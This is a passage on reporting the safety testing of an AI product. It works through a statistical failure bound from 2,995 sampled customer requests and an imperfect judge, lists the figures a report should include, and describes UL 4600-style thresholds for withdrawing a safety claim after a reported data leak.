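> We tested the current version on 2,995 requests drawn at random from those our customers sent last month. Our judge found no failures. In a separate check, the judge detected 90% of known failures. If it detects the same share on real requests, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.11% of requests like these cause a failure.

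The 0.11% comes from dividing 0.1%, the bound for 2,995 clean tests, by 0.9, the judge's catch rate. The claim covers all kinds of failure together, so it would be too weak for leaked addresses if the company considered one leak in 1,000 requests unacceptable.

Several figures should accompany these statements. Kaur's reporting template asks for many of them, and the others are specific to maps:

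- the version the company searched and the version customers use
- the axes and levels, who chose them, and any changes after the search began
- the number of cells visited, failing, cleared and unreached, with an explanation for each gap
- the severity that counts as a failure, and the highest severity found
- the number of tests, and the number of separate searches that started from scratch
- the judge's rates of missed failures and false alarms, and the number of known examples behind them
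- how often the search finds planted defects, and how often it reports failures in acceptable versions
- for a random sample, its source and dates, the number of requests, the number of failures and the resulting bound
- the defeaters the company hasn't answered, and who accepted the remaining risk

The company should also state in advance what would make it withdraw the claim. UL 4600 requires measurements that are each tied to a claim in the safety argument and have a threshold, and crossing the threshold means the claim no longer holds. Some count harm that has already happened, and others give early warning. The company could count confirmed leaks and also track the share of real requests that fall in the 4 unreached cells.

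Herd, Heinemann and colleagues raise confidence gradually while a measurement stays within its threshold and cut it immediately when the measurement crosses that threshold. The company has good reason to be as strict. If a customer reports a leak from a quiet cell, the company should withdraw its claims about that cell until it knows why the search missed the request, rather than average the report against months without complaints.
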